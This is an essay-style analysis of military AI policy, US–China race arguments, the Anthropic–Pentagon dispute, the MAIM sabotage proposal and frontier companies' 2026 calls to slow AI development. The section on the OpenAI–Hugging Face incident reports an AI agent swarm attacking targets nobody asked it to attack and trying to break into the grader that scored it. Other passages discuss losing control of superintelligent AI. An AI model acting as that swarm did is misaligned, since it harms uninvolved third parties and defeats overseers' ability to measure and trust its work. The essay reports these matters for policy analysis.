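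Thayer (2026) makes the argument more moderately in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but he objects to a company supplying an essential military system while keeping control over lawful uses of it.

This is a good argument for buying from another supplier, but a much weaker one for threatening Anthropic's business with everyone else. Anthropic never disputed that the Pentagon could buy elsewhere, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch. The argument also assumes that the law already sets adequate limits, which Anthropic doubted in the case of surveillance. Congress could settle that question with more authority than either the Pentagon or a company.

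### The contracts that competitors signed

Hegseth was right that he had other suppliers. Elon Musk's xAI had agreed to "all lawful use" of its Grok models on classified systems a few days before the deadline. OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the break with Anthropic. In April Google reportedly agreed to let the Pentagon use its models in classified work for any lawful government purpose.

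OpenAI said it shared Anthropic's concerns and had found a better way to address them. Its contract permits all lawful purposes but refers to existing laws and Pentagon policies on surveillance and human control of weapons. OpenAI also planned to run the models on its own cloud service, with its own safety systems and security-cleared staff. After criticism, it added a clause against deliberate domestic surveillance of Americans, and Altman admitted that the rushed deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". In a memo to his staff, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater". He had a stake in the dispute, but a limit that mostly restates the law does leave the Pentagon more freedom than a separate prohibition would.

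An example shows how the Pentagon's demand changes developers' incentives. Suppose two equally good developers compete for contracts worth 100, and the Pentagon prefers whichever one accepts unrestricted use. If both insist on limits, the Pentagon still needs a model, so they share the work and earn 50 each. If only one insists, it earns nothing and its rival earns 100. If both accept unrestricted use, they again earn 50 each.

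Each developer therefore earns 50 more by giving way, whatever its rival does. If both give way, each earns the same as if both had refused, but the limits are gone. This is the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, except that here a customer creates it by choosing whom to reward. A penalty for refusing, such as the designation, adds to the pressure. The trade group CCIA, in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), complains that the appeals ruling has left other contractors less certain about what could get them excluded.

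The developers' models aren't interchangeable, which gave Anthropic some protection. In April it announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong cybersecurity skills, and the National Security Agency reportedly began using it within weeks, even though the agency is part of the Pentagon. Senior White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on the model the same month. Some of the public also rewarded the refusal, and Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store the day after the break. A developer with a clear technical lead can therefore refuse some demands and survive, though one that is easy to replace probably can't. Similarly, the leader in the 2013 race model can take more safety precautions.

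Employees also weakened the pressure a little. Some OpenAI and Google staff filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the appeals court, although their employers stood to gain from its exclusion. But a law would protect the two limits better than such support, because if Congress prohibited these uses, no developer could win a contract by agreeing to them.

### The 2026 summit on military AI

Such a law would bind only American forces, and the Pentagon would object that it left China's unrestricted. Governments have discussed shared principles at a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The third took place in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026, three weeks before Hegseth's ultimatum.

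Only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed its declaration. They included Canada, France, Germany, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, South Korea and Ukraine, but not the United States or China. The declaration's 20 principles, which are not legally binding, include human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, and thorough testing.

Support from the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, has shrunk as the summit texts have become more specific. Both endorsed a short call to action at the first summit, in The Hague in 2023. The United States endorsed a more detailed blueprint in Seoul in 2024, but China didn't. The United States later reversed its position, probably more because of the change of administration in Washington than because of the wording.

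Ruben Brekelmans, then the Dutch defence minister, described the governments' position in A Coruña as a prisoner's dilemma. A non-binding declaration can't resolve the dilemma, because it gives a government no assurance that its rivals will comply.

### UN talks on autonomous weapons

A treaty could bind rivals at once. Countries have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule.

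The convention's review conference in Geneva, from 16 to 20 November 2026, could have started formal negotiations. By midweek, 98 countries supported a legally binding agreement, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But the United States and Russia blocked the conference from authorising treaty negotiations (Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons*, 2026). Instead, a group of experts will continue drafting rules until 2028 and recommend whether they should be legally binding, according to the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026).

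Both countries have long argued that existing laws of war, which forbid attacks on civilians, are sufficient. The United States has added that more precise weapons could reduce civilian casualties. That may be true of some systems, but existing law doesn't say how much control a human must keep over an attack. Campaigners want a treaty to settle that question. Human Rights Watch warned before the conference that inaction would leave civilians "dangerously exposed" (*Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*, 2026). China says it supports a ban, but defines the prohibited weapons so narrowly that few real ones would qualify.

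Inspectors would also struggle to check compliance. Fujimoto and Benz give the example of a Cold War treaty that banned one Soviet missile, the SS-20, but not the SS-25, which looked the same from the outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. But a drone's ability to attack without human approval depends largely on its software, which its owner can change after the inspectors have left.

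The 98 countries could negotiate a treaty of their own, as other countries did for anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Those treaties reduced the use of both weapons, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might make them less acceptable, but it would leave the three main military rivals free to keep building them.

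## The proposal for an American Manhattan Project to build human-level AI

A government that can't bind its rivals with a treaty may try to get ahead of them instead. In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission proposed that the US race to build human-level AI. Congress created the Commission in 2000 to report every year on how trade with China affects national security. The Commission can only recommend laws to Congress.

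The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress Executive Summary and Recommendations* (2024) lists 32 recommendations and marks ten as especially important. The first of those ten is a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. All 12 commissioners voted for the report.

### What the Commission proposed

The commissioners asked Congress for two measures. One would authorise and fund multiyear government contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The other would give AI equipment a "DX rating", the highest priority in American defence purchasing. A supplier has to fill a DX order before any other, so an AI project could get chips or electrical transformers ahead of civilian buyers and most weapons programmes.

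The commissioners didn't say how much to spend, and Martina and Tong (2024) noted in *U.S. Government Commission Pushes Manhattan Project-Style AI Initiative* that the proposal lacked any specific investment strategy. But money may not be what developers lack most. The original Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, or roughly $35 billion in today's money, and big tech companies expected to spend more than 20 times the inflation-adjusted figure on AI infrastructure in 2026 alone. A state programme could probably help them more by giving them priority for equipment and protecting their secrets.

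The goal is also unclear. The Commission defined AGI as AI that is at least as good as humans in every cognitive domain, and added that it "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". The first part describes human-level AI but the second describes superintelligence, so Congress would have trouble telling when the programme had succeeded. The recommendation also includes no plan for keeping the resulting system under control.

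The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) describes a large Chinese effort to build an AI industry. China's state-led investment in computer chips had passed $150 billion since 2014, and a government-backed fund raised another $47.5 billion in May 2024. Government departments planned to increase the country's computing power by about half between 2023 and 2025. China was also developing AI for military uses such as uncrewed vehicles and faster decision-making.

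But much of the same evidence showed China behind. Its chipmakers trailed by about five years in mass-producing the most advanced processors. Industry insiders thought its generative AI was at least a year behind, and Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, said two years. Chinese developers also had to test their models on at least 20,000 questions to check that the answers were politically safe. This evidence supports protecting America's lead more than it supports a crash programme. The estimates are now old, and the gap between the best models has since shrunk to months. That strengthens the worry about losing a race, but it also casts doubt on whether the United States could win one by a wide margin.

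### What the government has done since

The nearest equivalent so far is the Genesis Mission, though its stated aim is faster science rather than AGI.

The Trump administration has adopted the language of a race more readily than the proposed project. It called its 2025 AI strategy *Winning the Race*, and Trump has since written, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" But it has repeatedly loosened controls on selling advanced chips to China, and allowed exports of Nvidia's H200 under certain conditions. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, take this as a sign that the US government hasn't consistently behaved as though it were racing. If it thought a lead of a few months would decide the future of the world, it presumably wouldn't allow these sales.

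In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) agree with the Commission that American leadership in AGI is vital, but think the Manhattan Project was too narrow a template. They prefer the Apollo programme, which they describe as an effort by the whole of society.

### The argument for a state race

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a state race in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected superintelligence to give whoever had it a military advantage "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons", so he argued that the United States had to build it before China. He also thought a healthy lead would make AI safer, because the leading country could use part of it for safety work and then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength.

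Amodei made a related argument the same year, that a coalition of democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". He hoped for an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. His later dispute with the Pentagon was about two uses of AI, not this goal.

The military argument depends on AI speeding up weapons research. Once AI can do the work of a good scientist, its owner can run many copies at once. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, think a century of technological progress in a decade is likely if AI development continues without an agreement to slow down.

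Suppose the United States gets such an AI six months before China, and American researchers use it to make five years of ordinary progress in that time. Chinese researchers make half a year's progress over the same period, so China is 4.5 years behind when it gets its own AI. The table shows how much that result depends on the assumptions.

| Assumptions | Gap when the rival also has the AI, in years of ordinary research |
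|---|---|
| Six-month lead, ten times normal speed | 4.5 |
| The rival steals the AI after three months | 2.3 |
| A fifth of the research can't go any faster | 1.3 |
| Six-month lead, 100 times normal speed | 49.5 |

The third row includes tests that can't be sped up, such as flying a prototype or waiting for a material to corrode. If these make up a fifth of all research time and the rest goes ten times faster, a year of ordinary research takes 0.2 + 0.8/10 = 0.28 years, which is only about 3.6 times normal speed.

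Whether 4.5 years amounts to several generations of weapons depends on the weapon. Small drone designs can change within months, so the leader might be many generations ahead. A new submarine or fighter aircraft usually takes more than a decade to develop, so the leader would be less than one generation ahead. A lead of several generations in every type of weapon would take something closer to the last row.

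The advantage is also brief in calendar time. When both countries work at ten times normal speed, the one behind needs only about five and a half months to reach any design the leader already has. The leader would have to use its advantage quickly, or hope that AI research compounds and keeps widening the gap.

### Secrecy and production

An American lead in AI would last only if rivals couldn't steal the technology. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, four years after the United States, with the help of spies inside the Manhattan Project. AI may be easier to steal, because a trained model is a set of files. In his chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, cites a RAND finding that frontier developers were years away from reliably keeping out the most capable state hackers, although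 the companies themselves expected to build extremely capable systems within months or years. Government help with security could be the most useful part of any state programme, but it would have to come before the acceleration. Otherwise a rival could steal the results, and American public money would speed up AI development in both countries.

Rivals will react to the project unless its existence is also secret. Keeping it secret seems hopeless when Congress debates the programme in public and the work needs some of the largest data centres in the world.

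In another chapter of the Perry World House volume, the political scientist James Fearon points out that after a better weapon is designed, someone still has to build the factories, settle thousands of small decisions about production, and work out how soldiers will use it. People and organisations disagree about many of these decisions, and a better design doesn't settle those disagreements. If this takes two years, the leader has nothing new on the battlefield in that time, and its rival can notice and respond. Robots might eventually shorten the delay, but building them would take time too.

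### Nuclear deterrence

Even much better weapons may not be decisive against a country with nuclear weapons. Until 1945, an army had to defeat its enemy's forces before it could destroy the enemy's cities. Nuclear weapons removed that step. Fearon's example is North Korea, which has 2% of China's population, 7% of the United States' population, and a tiny economy. Yet none of its much stronger rivals can safely invade it. If AI made the American economy ten times larger, North Korea would still be just as dangerous to invade.

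To escape this, a country would have to destroy nearly all of its rival's nuclear weapons in one attack or stop nearly all of them in flight. Fearon doubts that AI could do either reliably. An attacker would have to find and hit submarines, mobile launchers, aircraft and buried stores at almost the same moment. Thousands of pieces of equipment would have to work the first time, without a full rehearsal. AI might plan the attack better, but intelligence can't replace missing information. For example, even a superintelligence couldn't know in advance which plan a commander will choose by a private coin toss.

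Missile defence has a similar weakness, because the defender has to stop nearly everything, and the attacker can respond by adding decoys, using missiles that manoeuvre unpredictably, or smuggling a bomb into a port. A hostile AI might break into the computers that control nuclear weapons, but the weapons' owner can disconnect the most important computers from outside networks and use printed codes.

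Rendall and colleagues aren't reassured, and compare people who speculate about what superintelligence can do to a nuclear arsenal with gorillas trying to work out how humans might defeat them. The comparison is a fair warning against certainty, but it would justify almost any fear, so it is a poor basis for a defence programme. Fearon's argument seems strong for AI that is somewhat better than human experts, but weaker the more powerful the hypothetical AI is. He concedes that he can't see a defence against an AI that could control people's minds.

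He also accepts that AI could matter a great deal in a conventional war. For example, better targeting might help China disable American forces near Taiwan at the start of an attack. Governments have good reason to want such an advantage, but it is much smaller than a decisive strategic advantage and wouldn't justify accepting a large risk of catastrophe.

### How winning could go wrong

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman suppose, contrary to Fearon, that superintelligence would let its first owner overpower every other country, and that governments know this. They conclude that a race would then be self-defeating.

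The first danger is war, because China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their existence and might attack it before it was finished. A cyberattack or a limited strike on data centres and chip factories might be enough to remove the American lead, and the attacker could hope that the United States wouldn't start a nuclear war in response. A country can race without much danger of being attacked only if its rivals don't understand what is at stake, don't know about the project, or think they can win themselves. Rivals will think they can win only if the race is close, and the 2013 model predicts the least safety in close races.

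Rendall and colleagues are less sure that anyone would attack. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and starting a war with a nuclear power over a computing project would be hard to explain to the public. But Rendall and colleagues think the danger would rise sharply if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself. They also worry about ordinary crises. An AI system's military value is harder to measure than the size of a missile arsenal, so each side might believe it would win a war. Faster weapons would leave leaders less time to think, and a country that thought it was falling behind might let AI take part in decisions to launch nuclear weapons. Taiwan makes all of these risks worse, because it manufactures a large share of the world's advanced chips and China claims it.

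The country that finishes first then has to keep control of what it has built. Katzke and Futerman point out that an AI able to defeat a superpower's armed forces could also defeat those of the country that made it, though they don't estimate the chance of losing control. A decisive advantage requires capabilities to rise very fast, which would leave little time to notice and correct a dangerous system, and racing would leave even less. Aschenbrenner's answer is that the leading country can use some of its lead to work on safety. It could, but a government that believes six months will decide the future of the world will be reluctant to give up three of them. Rendall and colleagues add that Aschenbrenner assumed an American government would make safety a priority, and they see little sign of this under Trump.

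The last danger is domestic, and it complicates the argument for winning the race to protect democracy. An AI that could overpower foreign armies would give whoever commanded it enormous power over their own country. Courts, legislatures and elections limit a president partly because governing takes the cooperation of many officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse an order. A president with enough obedient AI systems would need far fewer of these people. A fast and secret project would also give the public little chance to object in time.

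These dangers come one after another, so the chances of avoiding them multiply. If the United States had an illustrative 80% chance of avoiding each of the three, it would have only a 51% chance of avoiding them all. This is why a government shouldn't be satisfied with being fairly confident about each step.

Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that their argument applies only to a race for a decisive advantage. Most American politicians have the more modest goal of staying generally ahead of China in technology. The argument also doesn't show that racing is worse than losing. Rendall and colleagues answer this point partly by listing defeat as a danger of racing, since an American crash programme could push China into a contest that China then wins.

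Fearon's argument and Katzke and Futerman's can't both apply in full, because one denies the decisive advantage that the other assumes. But supporters of a state race have a problem either way. If superintelligence would cancel nuclear deterrence, rivals have a reason to attack the project, and if it wouldn't, building it six months before rivals is worth much less.

One country can reduce some of this danger without waiting for an agreement. Rendall and colleagues recommend that governments share methods for keeping AI under control, since no country gains when a rival loses control of its AI. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. AI safety methods may be harder to share, because some also make a model more useful.

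### Whether China is racing

The Commission's recommendation makes most sense if China is already trying to build superintelligence before the United States does. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI." In *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, Garrison Lovely (2024) looked for support for this claim in the full 793-page report. He found only a handful of mentions of AGI, all in the passages recommending that the United States build it. He also found basic errors, such as references to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed.

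Much of the evidence about China's intentions is ambiguous. The State Council's 2017 plan called for China to lead the world in AI by 2030. But its target for the industry was 1 trillion yuan, or about $138 billion at the exchange rate the Commission used, slightly less than an ordinary market forecast that Lovely cites for the same year. It seems like a plan for a successful industry, and it also called for AI laws and ethical standards. In November 2024, President Xi Jinping reportedly told President Biden that he wanted more dialogue and cooperation, and described AI as a global challenge.

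Rendall and colleagues reached a similar view in October 2026. They don't see the secrecy or tight control over technology that marked the nuclear arms race, and they don't think China's public statements or visible behaviour show that it is trying to reach superintelligence first.

The public evidence doesn't settle whether China is racing to build human-level AI. A reader called Seth replied to Lovely's article that a 2017 plan is almost no evidence of what Chinese leaders privately want now, and that a decision to race would probably be recent. Like Lovely, he doubted that China was racing, but he thought the American push might persuade it to start. Leaders also have reason to sound more cooperative than they are. The commissioners received classified briefings and could put material in a secret annex, so the lack of public evidence doesn't prove that they had none.

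If Chinese companies compete hard enough, China could reach human-level AI without its government ever deciding to race for it. Alibaba has a roadmap to superintelligence, and DeepSeek surprised American observers with its R1 model in January 2025. So the United States can reasonably worry about Chinese capabilities even if Lovely is right about the Chinese government's intentions.

Intentions matter more for an agreement. If both governments would rather hold back, as in a trust dilemma, then a false belief that China is racing could start the race both want to avoid. A similar mistake helped justify a large American build-up in the late 1950s, when politicians warned of a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union. Later intelligence showed that the Soviets had four intercontinental missiles while the United States had dozens. The Manhattan Project itself began as a race with Germany, and it continued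 even though American investigators had learned by the end of 1944 that Germany was nowhere near a bomb.

On present evidence, China wants to be a leading AI power and its companies want to build the most capable systems they can. There is only weak evidence that its government is running a crash programme to build superintelligence.

### Companies and the race story

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, concludes in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2026) that the idea of an AI race with China "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". In *When the Chips Are Down* (2026), he, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim examine the role of technology companies in spreading this idea. They also warn that a race would encourage secrecy and make it harder for the US and China to cooperate on safety research.

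Rendall and colleagues, who draw on this work, note that much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry. In August 2026, for example, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called for measures that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". In 2024, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, spoke of a "compute gap", a phrase that closely resembles "missile gap".

The companies benefit from the story that China is about to win, because it makes safety rules seem to help an enemy and public money for data centres seem like defence spending. The Commission's plan would send much of that money to the same companies. The companies also know more about AI than most officials do, so officials rely on them to judge the threat. Rendall and colleagues compare this with earlier cases in which groups with inside knowledge and something to gain exaggerated foreign dangers.

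Executives can have a financial interest in a claim and still be right, and some surely believe what they say. Companies in the industry also have different interests, since Nvidia makes money by selling chips to China while AI developers gain if their Chinese competitors can't buy them. But officials should look for evidence about China from people who won't profit from the answer.

### Deterrence by sabotage

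Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, opposed a Manhattan Project for AI in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) because they thought rivals would act to stop it. They proposed an alternative that uses this likely reaction to create stability. If every major power knows that others will sabotage any attempt to dominate the world with AI, none has much reason to try.

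They called this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A state would begin by spying on its rival's AI projects. If it saw a bid for dominance, it could secretly corrupt a model's training, then attack the data centre's computers or power supply, and finally bomb the building. Hendrycks and his co-authors recommended that states make these steps clear in advance and build large data centres away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

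The idea is attractive because it doesn't depend on trust or a treaty, the major powers already spy on and hack each other, and it would reduce what a racer can expect to win. But Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argued within a month that it probably wouldn't work. The comparison with nuclear weapons also fails in several ways.

Sabotage may not do enough damage to deter anyone. Suppose the leader is six months ahead, and an attack has a 50% chance of delaying it by four months. The expected delay is two months, so the leader still expects to finish four months ahead. Nobody can restore a city destroyed in a nuclear attack, but a developer can keep copies of a model in several places and resume training elsewhere. Repeated attacks might use up the lead, but the developer would also learn from each one how to protect itself.

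A rival would also struggle to know when to attack, because work inside a data centre is hidden, unlike a missile launch. The clearest warning would be AI that rapidly improves itself, but by then there might be very little time left. In the earlier example, if a rival hesitated for three months, the leader would gain more than two years' worth of research.

The threat may not be believable either. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless, and they say it is unclear whether cyberattacks alone would be enough. A leader who doubts the threat will keep building, and if the threat was real, this will lead to an attack on the territory of a nuclear power.

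The most serious difference is timing. A country relying on nuclear deterrence can wait, because it can still retaliate after an attack, but one relying on sabotage has to act before its rival finishes. That gives it a reason to strike early and on uncertain evidence. The target has a reason to hide its work, which makes the evidence worse. Hendrycks and his co-authors hoped that more transparency and inspections would help. They probably would, but two governments willing to open their data centres to each other would already have much of what they need for an agreement to hold back.

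## AI companies' calls to slow down in 2026

Frontier developers could slow down without waiting for their governments to agree. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. It also asked governments to impose a pause if the laboratories didn't quickly arrange a public and verifiable one. Tens of thousands of people signed, including Elon Musk, who announced his own AI company that July. No laboratory paused. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that none could be confident the others would follow.

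Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says a pause made little sense in 2023 because developers would not have known what to do with the extra time. Models then couldn't act coherently as agents or carry out serious deception. He writes that slowing down to study their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, and that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk.

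This argument is reasonable for technical research. But the letter was also meant to give governments time to set up regulators and audits, and lawmakers didn't need to wait for a dangerous model to begin that work. By 2026, governments had less time to do it, and the companies had far more money at stake.

### The employees' statement

The companies' own calls began in June 2026 with an Anthropic essay on recursive self-improvement. Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. In other words, Anthropic saw its position as a trust dilemma.

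In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). *Pacing the Frontier* says that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow the whole frontier deliberately. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

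The signatories included Amodei and Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and senior staff at Google. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed partly because the statement helps establish common knowledge. In a trust dilemma, each side has to know that the others also prefer joint restraint, and a public statement signed by rivals' chief scientists helps show this. But signing requires almost no sacrifice, so it is weak evidence of what a company will do when a delay becomes expensive.

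### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

Amodei gives two reasons for deciding that Anthropic's existing safety work wasn't enough. One is that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI increasingly helps build newer AI systems. The other is an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

In his account, a swarm of AI agents carried out cyberattacks on targets that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. Agents sacrificed themselves so that the group could succeed. The swarm also tried to break into the "grader", the system that scored its performance.

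Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei worries about an equally misaligned but more capable swarm. He thinks that within 6 to 12 months, such a swarm could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He gives no calculation for this forecast, so it is best read as an informed guess.

The incident probably changed minds because loss of control had until then been largely theoretical. Executives also couldn't dismiss it as one careless rival's failure, since similar but less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic and elsewhere. The incident should have made restraint more attractive to anyone who took it seriously, because it raised the expected loss from racing.

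The companies faced other pressures too. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) also mentions an Anthropic researcher who had just resigned with a dire warning about the technology. The midterm elections were less than two months away, and legislators had begun to think restricting AI could win them votes.

### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September Amodei proposed a plan with three steps, which could overlap:

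1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier developer gives a team of outsiders the kind of access its employees have, including offices, badges and laptops. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Frontier developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law stands in the way.
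3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed itself only to the evaluators. They make a slowdown easier to verify but don't slow anything down themselves.

For the global step, Amodei ranked possible agreements by difficulty. He thought a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, was the most feasible. Agreeing to test models before release would be harder, and agreeing on a speed limit for recursive self-improvement would be harder still. He compared such a limit to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but let each side keep its deterrent.

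Amodei also wrote that democracies should not slow down without China by more than their lead, because Chinese projects would then pull ahead. In November he estimated that this lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. By his figures, democracies acting alone could gain at most a year, the low end of the "year or two" that he thinks would make a large difference.

Two papers answer the objection that a slowdown would let China catch up. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which train on the outputs of American models and could steal American algorithms. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that America's real advantage is having about nine times as much AI computing power as China, and that this advantage becomes more valuable as AI does more of the research.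 Parrack's argument is weaker if export controls on chips fail, or if China pools its computing power and the United States doesn't.

### What the other companies promised

Within nine hours, the heads of three rival developers had publicly supported Amodei. Their statements committed them to much less than Berkowitz (2026) suggests in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, which says that "industry moguls vowed to limit themselves" that day.

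| | Response | Commitment | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" | Embedded evaluators | How much OpenAI would slow down, and when |
| Elon Musk, SpaceXAI | "Dario is right" | None | Whether SpaceXAI would change anything |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | The direction is correct, but the details need work | None | Which details, and what Google would accept |

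Altman went furthest. He welcomed federal safety standards and said OpenAI didn't need to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. The day before, he had said in an interview that OpenAI wouldn't go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do.

Agreeing was easy because nobody had settled what pacing would involve. Two months later, Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, still complained that "no one knows what that means". He thinks this vagueness lets supporters claim benefits that wouldn't follow and opponents attack measures nobody wants. On the evening of 12 September, David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, their appeal was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election trick.

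### What evaluators can report

Competition between companies soon limited what embedded evaluators could publish. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and published its findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the information could speed up other developers.

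A detailed account of how Anthropic automates research could help its rivals automate theirs, which would defeat the purpose. But without that evidence, outsiders have to trust METR's judgement, including rivals who need to know whether Anthropic is slowing down. Arms inspectors face the same conflict between proof and secrecy. One way round it is to let the same evaluators work inside several companies and report only whether each has kept a specific promise.

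Anthropic has also begun to publish some figures about itself. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of its AI research is done by AI systems, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. If every frontier developer published comparable figures, outsiders could at least see whether the industry was speeding up.

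### The antitrust problem

Competitors who agree to slow down may be breaking the law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts weigh the benefits of most agreements between competitors against the harm to competition, but they condemn a few kinds, including agreements to limit output, without considering any justification. Felstead points out that a joint pause has this form, since competitors would agree to stop developing and releasing products.

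Even if a court did weigh the benefits, it might not accept safety as one of them. In 1978 an association of engineers argued before the Supreme Court that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous work. The Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". AI developers could reply that an AI catastrophe would harm people far outside the market, but they might spend years in court finding out whether judges would accept that defense. A company that loses can owe three times the damages, and state attorneys general can sue even if the federal government chooses not to.

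Felstead applies this to a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers pause work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. The legal risk is low if each company decides for itself whether to pause, higher if each signs a contract with the same auditor, and highest if the companies sign an agreement with one another. Notification duties, verification and penalties would make a pause more reliable but would also help a plaintiff prove that the companies had an agreement.

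Four chatbot subscribers filed the first lawsuit on 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay. They sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow AI development. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordinating on pace would need a waiver and Altman's remark that OpenAI wouldn't wait for one.

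The case looks weak on that evidence. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that plaintiffs need more than parallel behaviour to suggest an illegal agreement, and a three-word post by Musk is weak evidence of one. But companies in a trust dilemma have to tell one another what they would do, and the suit gives their lawyers a reason to advise against it.

Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow waiver to allow coordination on safety. The request found little support:

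- The Trump administration dismissed the companies' approach to Congress and regulators as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360 describes the exemption they sought as broad.
- Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse.
- Most of the antitrust experts who contributed to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.
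- Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, a lawyer's analysis, argues that existing law already leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

The experts are probably right that guidance is enough for sharing test results or security methods. It is less useful for an agreement to slow down, because guidance from federal regulators doesn't stop subscribers or state attorneys general from suing. A US waiver also wouldn't remove the legal risk abroad, and Constantin (2026) notes in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that there is nobody in Europe to ask for one.

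A law requiring all frontier developers to stop at the same danger threshold would avoid the problem, because companies that obey a legal duty aren't conspiring. Companies also wouldn't have to trust their rivals' promises. Felstead wrote in June that this was the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term. The White House Accord in September called for steps similar to Amodei's but was not such a law.

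### Anthropic's measures of 30 November

Eleven weeks after his first essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had taken some steps alone. It had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights (the files that make up a trained model) from theft and improve the model's alignment.

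As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

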